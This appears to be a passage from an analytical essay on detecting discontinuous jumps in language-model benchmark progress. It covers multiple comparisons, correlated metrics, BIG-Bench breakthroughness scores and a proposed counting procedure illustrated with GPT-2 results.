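*Predictions for GPT-N* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 63 benchmarks, counting subtypes, each with no examples, one example and a few examples in the prompt. That could produce 189 scores. Among so many, a few may be far above their trends even if the release was ordinary.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. In AI Impacts' study, 1.4% of new data points were robust jumps of a century or more. If 40 unrelated metrics each had that chance of such a jump, the chance of at least one would be

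1 − 0.986⁴⁰ = 43%

If the 40 metrics always jumped together, the chance of finding a jump would be only 1.4%. Real benchmarks are somewhere between these extremes. The 1.4% is probably too high for ordinary metrics, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps. But whatever the starting rate, checking more metrics raises the chance of finding a jump.

### One event, several jumps

AI Impacts left out close copies of metrics that had jumped, but its 38 trends covered only about 21 areas of technology, so its 88 jumps came from 63 events. Columbus's second voyage, for example, caused jumps of more than a century on three trends. Passengers, messages and weapons all crossed the Atlantic at the speed of a ship, so one crossing changed all three records.

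Some events also caused more than one of the 14 jumps that were both robust and worth at least a century of earlier progress. The Pyramid of Djoser caused three, and the Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight caused two each. Seven other events caused one each.

A language model release is also one event, however many benchmarks it moves, so an estimate of how often releases jump should count releases rather than benchmarks. If one model jumps on twelve coding benchmarks and the next eleven models jump on none, one release in twelve has jumped.

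Small changes in a metric's definition can also multiply or remove jumps. Grace points out that the telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Someone tracking delivery times for messages of 100, 200 and 300 words would have found three enormous jumps, but none for messages of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 words.

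Some metrics also jump more often than others. Of the 20 trends in which AI Impacts found a jump, 14 had at least two jumps. If a metric jumps at every second release, another jump is weak evidence that the latest release was unusual.

### Whether one jump is enough

A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a 2020 LessWrong post by Nuño Sempere, argued that one jump is all that matters if it is in the right place. Sempere had suggested that GPT-3 was "maybe a discontinuity for language models". Another participant objected that GPT-3 was almost a central example of continuous progress by typical metrics such as perplexity.

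The commenter replied that this way of checking makes jumps look rarer than they are. Because no single task is the one that matters, a jump on any "strategically significant" dimension is enough to count. GPT-3 could be on trend in perplexity and still have jumped in reasoning, common sense, writing or programming. However, the commenter thought GPT-3 had probably continued earlier trends on every strategically important dimension.

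On this view, the share of metrics that jump doesn't matter. If a model suddenly becomes much better at breaking into computers, 39 unremarkable results on other tests don't make it any safer. But looking for a jump in any dimension makes false alarms more likely, because each extra dimension is another chance to find one. The argument is much stronger if someone names the important dimensions before the release. As an example of how to choose them, another participant said that a jump in diagnosing cancer seems unconcerning, but a jump in predicting geopolitics is more worrying.

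A different commenter criticized the search for smooth trends, arguing that with enough archives, variables and hindsight, people can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus case counts followed a smooth line, but the pandemic was not gradual in any useful sense. The commenter proposed asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. Progress in large ships, for instance, may have looked very different to people in Tokugawa Japan or the Aztec empire than to shipbuilders.

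As in the argument over GPT-3 and Penn Treebank, the objection applies equally to jumps that people find by searching afterwards.

Sempere tried to avoid searching for jumps by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list made for another purpose, then judged each one, mostly from its Wikipedia article. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Sempere called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the technologies) and guessed that about 4 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump.

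The metrics were not fixed, although the list was. *Techprior database broad vs specific categories* (Sempere, 2020) counts the Wright brothers' invention as a discontinuity in aviation. AI Impacts' series of airspeed records starts in 1903, the year of the brothers' first powered flight, and its only jump of ten years came in 1956. Both results can be right, because Sempere judged the invention as a whole and AI Impacts measured one quantity.

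A participant who had worked on AI Impacts' study also pointed out that Sempere's categories differ in breadth, from robotics to condoms. Because a broad category contains many technologies, most broad categories may contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Language models resemble a broad category, since one release affects translation, programming, mathematics and much else.

Sempere checked this by dividing the list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones. Big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%. Medium-sized jumps appeared in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones, which fits the objection. But those percentages represent only six broad categories and three narrow ones, and Sempere decided which categories were broad.

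### Why forty benchmarks are not forty votes

Scores on different benchmarks often rise together because they share a cause. For example, a larger training run can improve a model's arithmetic, reading and programming at once. When that happens, jumps on all three give little more information than a jump on one.

Scores on tasks that seem to have little in common can be strongly correlated. One example is two-digit addition and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how a passage continues. In published few-shot results for four GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means that they rise exactly in step. This fits the idea of a general factor, a single underlying ability that accounts for most of the differences in scores. Epoch AI's index depends on a similar idea, since it describes each model with one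 number.

Suppose we average the net years on n metrics, and each metric's result has the same variance, v. If r is the average correlation between pairs of metrics, then

variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of k unrelated metrics has a variance of v / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of unrelated metrics that would be equally informative:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

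With 40 metrics and an average correlation r of 0.6, k is 40 / 24.4, or about 1.6. Adding more metrics of the same kind hardly raises k, because it cannot exceed 1 / r. Even with 400 metrics, k would be less than 1.7.

| Average correlation | What 40 metrics are worth | Limit for any number of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | None |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The 0.6 is illustrative and would be correct if a general factor explained 60% of the variation in every metric's net years and the remaining variation was unrelated across metrics. The correlation of 0.89 can't replace it, because the four GPT-3 models differ mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size will correlate strongly. Similarly, two benchmarks that both rise for five years will have highly correlated scores even if their departures from trend are unrelated.

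The relevant correlation is between those departures. Estimating it would require calculating net years for many past releases on the same pairs of metrics, and few benchmarks last long enough for that. The departures are not identical, since Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of its four metrics but not on the fourth, WeirdML.

The formula also assumes that every metric's result varies by about the same amount. GPT-3's arithmetic scores break this assumption badly. Its raw results were 0.6 net years for two-digit addition and 185 for five-digit addition, so the five-digit result would almost entirely determine an average. A median is safer, though the formula doesn't apply to it exactly.

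The formula is for judging whether a release was early overall, and related metrics add little to that judgment. It also doesn't give the chance that at least one metric will jump. For someone worried about a single dangerous ability, the part of each score that the general factor doesn't explain may matter most.

Higher spending can also be a common cause. In the thread, one participant argued that GPT-3 was better because OpenAI had spent more to follow a predicted trend, and that a jump in spending should be distinguished from a jump in technology. The participant estimated that even a secret trillion-dollar American project, at a time when projects cost about $100 million, would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Such a project might cause jumps on dozens of benchmarks, all resulting from one decision to spend more.

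### BIG-Bench's scores for gradual and sudden improvement

The paper that introduced BIG-Bench, the collection of language tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, measures sudden improvements differently. It tests models of increasing size and gives each task two scores. Linearity is high when performance improves steadily with size, and breakthroughness is high when most of the improvement comes in one or a few steps.

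Both scores start from the total improvement, I, which is the difference between the best and worst results. It is negative if the best result came from a smaller model than the worst. If d stands for the changes between each size and the next, then

linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

One huge step raises the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so it lowers linearity and leaves breakthroughness high. The table applies the formulas to GPT-3's few-shot arithmetic, using the five model sizes whose scores appear earlier. With five sizes, both measures would equal 4 if the score improved by the same amount at each step.

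| Task | Linearity | Breakthroughness | GPT-3's net years, raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 3-digit addition | 2.2 | 15 | 8.9 |
| 4-digit addition | 2.0 | 124 | 62.5 |

In BIG-Bench, tasks that improved gradually often depended on knowledge or memorisation. Tasks that improved suddenly often had several steps, or a scoring rule under which small changes in an answer could greatly change the score.

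Breakthroughness rises along with net years in the table, but it doesn't depend on release dates. If GPT-3 had been released nine years after Turing-NLG instead of three months, its breakthroughness on three-digit addition would still be 15, but it would have been on trend, with about zero net years.

The choice of model sizes also affects the count. GPT-3 has 13 times as many parameters as the next-largest model in the family, which is only twice as large as the one below it. Testing sizes between GPT-3 and the next-largest model might have divided the last big step into smaller ones. The number of BIG-Bench tasks with high breakthroughness is therefore not the number of jumps that a release made.

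### A procedure for counting

To judge a release on many metrics:

1. Fix the list before looking at the new model's scores. Include any single ability that would be important enough to report by itself.
2. Group metrics that use the same text, the same questions or nearly the same skill, and decide how to combine the results in each group.
3. Choose the rule for the curve and the starting date in advance, and use it for every metric.
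4. Keep metrics that you can't judge on the list, with the reason, such as too few earlier scores or an ambiguous result.
5. Report the lowest, middle and highest net years, along with the number of metrics tried, judged and grouped.

Leaving out the fourth step makes the share of metrics with a jump misleading. Suppose a release has 40 scores, of which 25 are on benchmarks too new to have a trend and 5 are on benchmarks too close to their ceiling to show a jump. If 2 of the other 10 show one, the report should include both "2 out of 40" and "2 out of 10", because the first alone makes jumps look rare and the second alone omits that 30 of the 40 scores were unusable.

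GPT-2 is a convenient example because OpenAI tested it on established datasets with published records. The table uses the longer trends from the earlier calculations and averages the results within each group. This example cannot satisfy the first step, because OpenAI chose the datasets and the scores are already well known.

| Group | Net years for each metric | Net years for the group |
|---|---|---|
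| LAMBADA | Perplexity 2.7, accuracy 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Wikipedia text | WikiText-2 1.7, WikiText-103 0.0, enwik8 and text8 not judged | 0.9 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity −6 | −6 |
| Children's Book Test | Common nouns and named entities not judged | No figure |

GPT-2 beat the record on seven of the eight datasets, but a model can beat a record and still be on trend. Six of the ten metrics have a figure in years. These figures range from six years late to 2.7 years early, so none reaches ten years. The median across the four groups with a figure is about 1.2 net years.

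Grouping matters most for the Wikipedia datasets. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share their test articles, so counting them separately would count the same articles twice. Averaging their results is a compromise. WikiText-103 is the fairer comparison, and using it alone would lower the group's figure from 0.9 to zero.

The third step has the largest effect. Someone free to pick a late starting date for each metric could report jumps of more than ten years on half of the metrics that have a figure. Each alternative trend is another chance to find a jump, so a report should give the number of trends tried as well as the number of metrics.

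A surprising result from such a search can still be useful as a prediction. If one metric out of 40 shows a large jump, the next step is to test both the new model and the old record holder on the same skill, using questions that weren't used to find the jump. The jump should appear again if the skill really improved, but will probably shrink if the score was lucky or came from training on similar questions.
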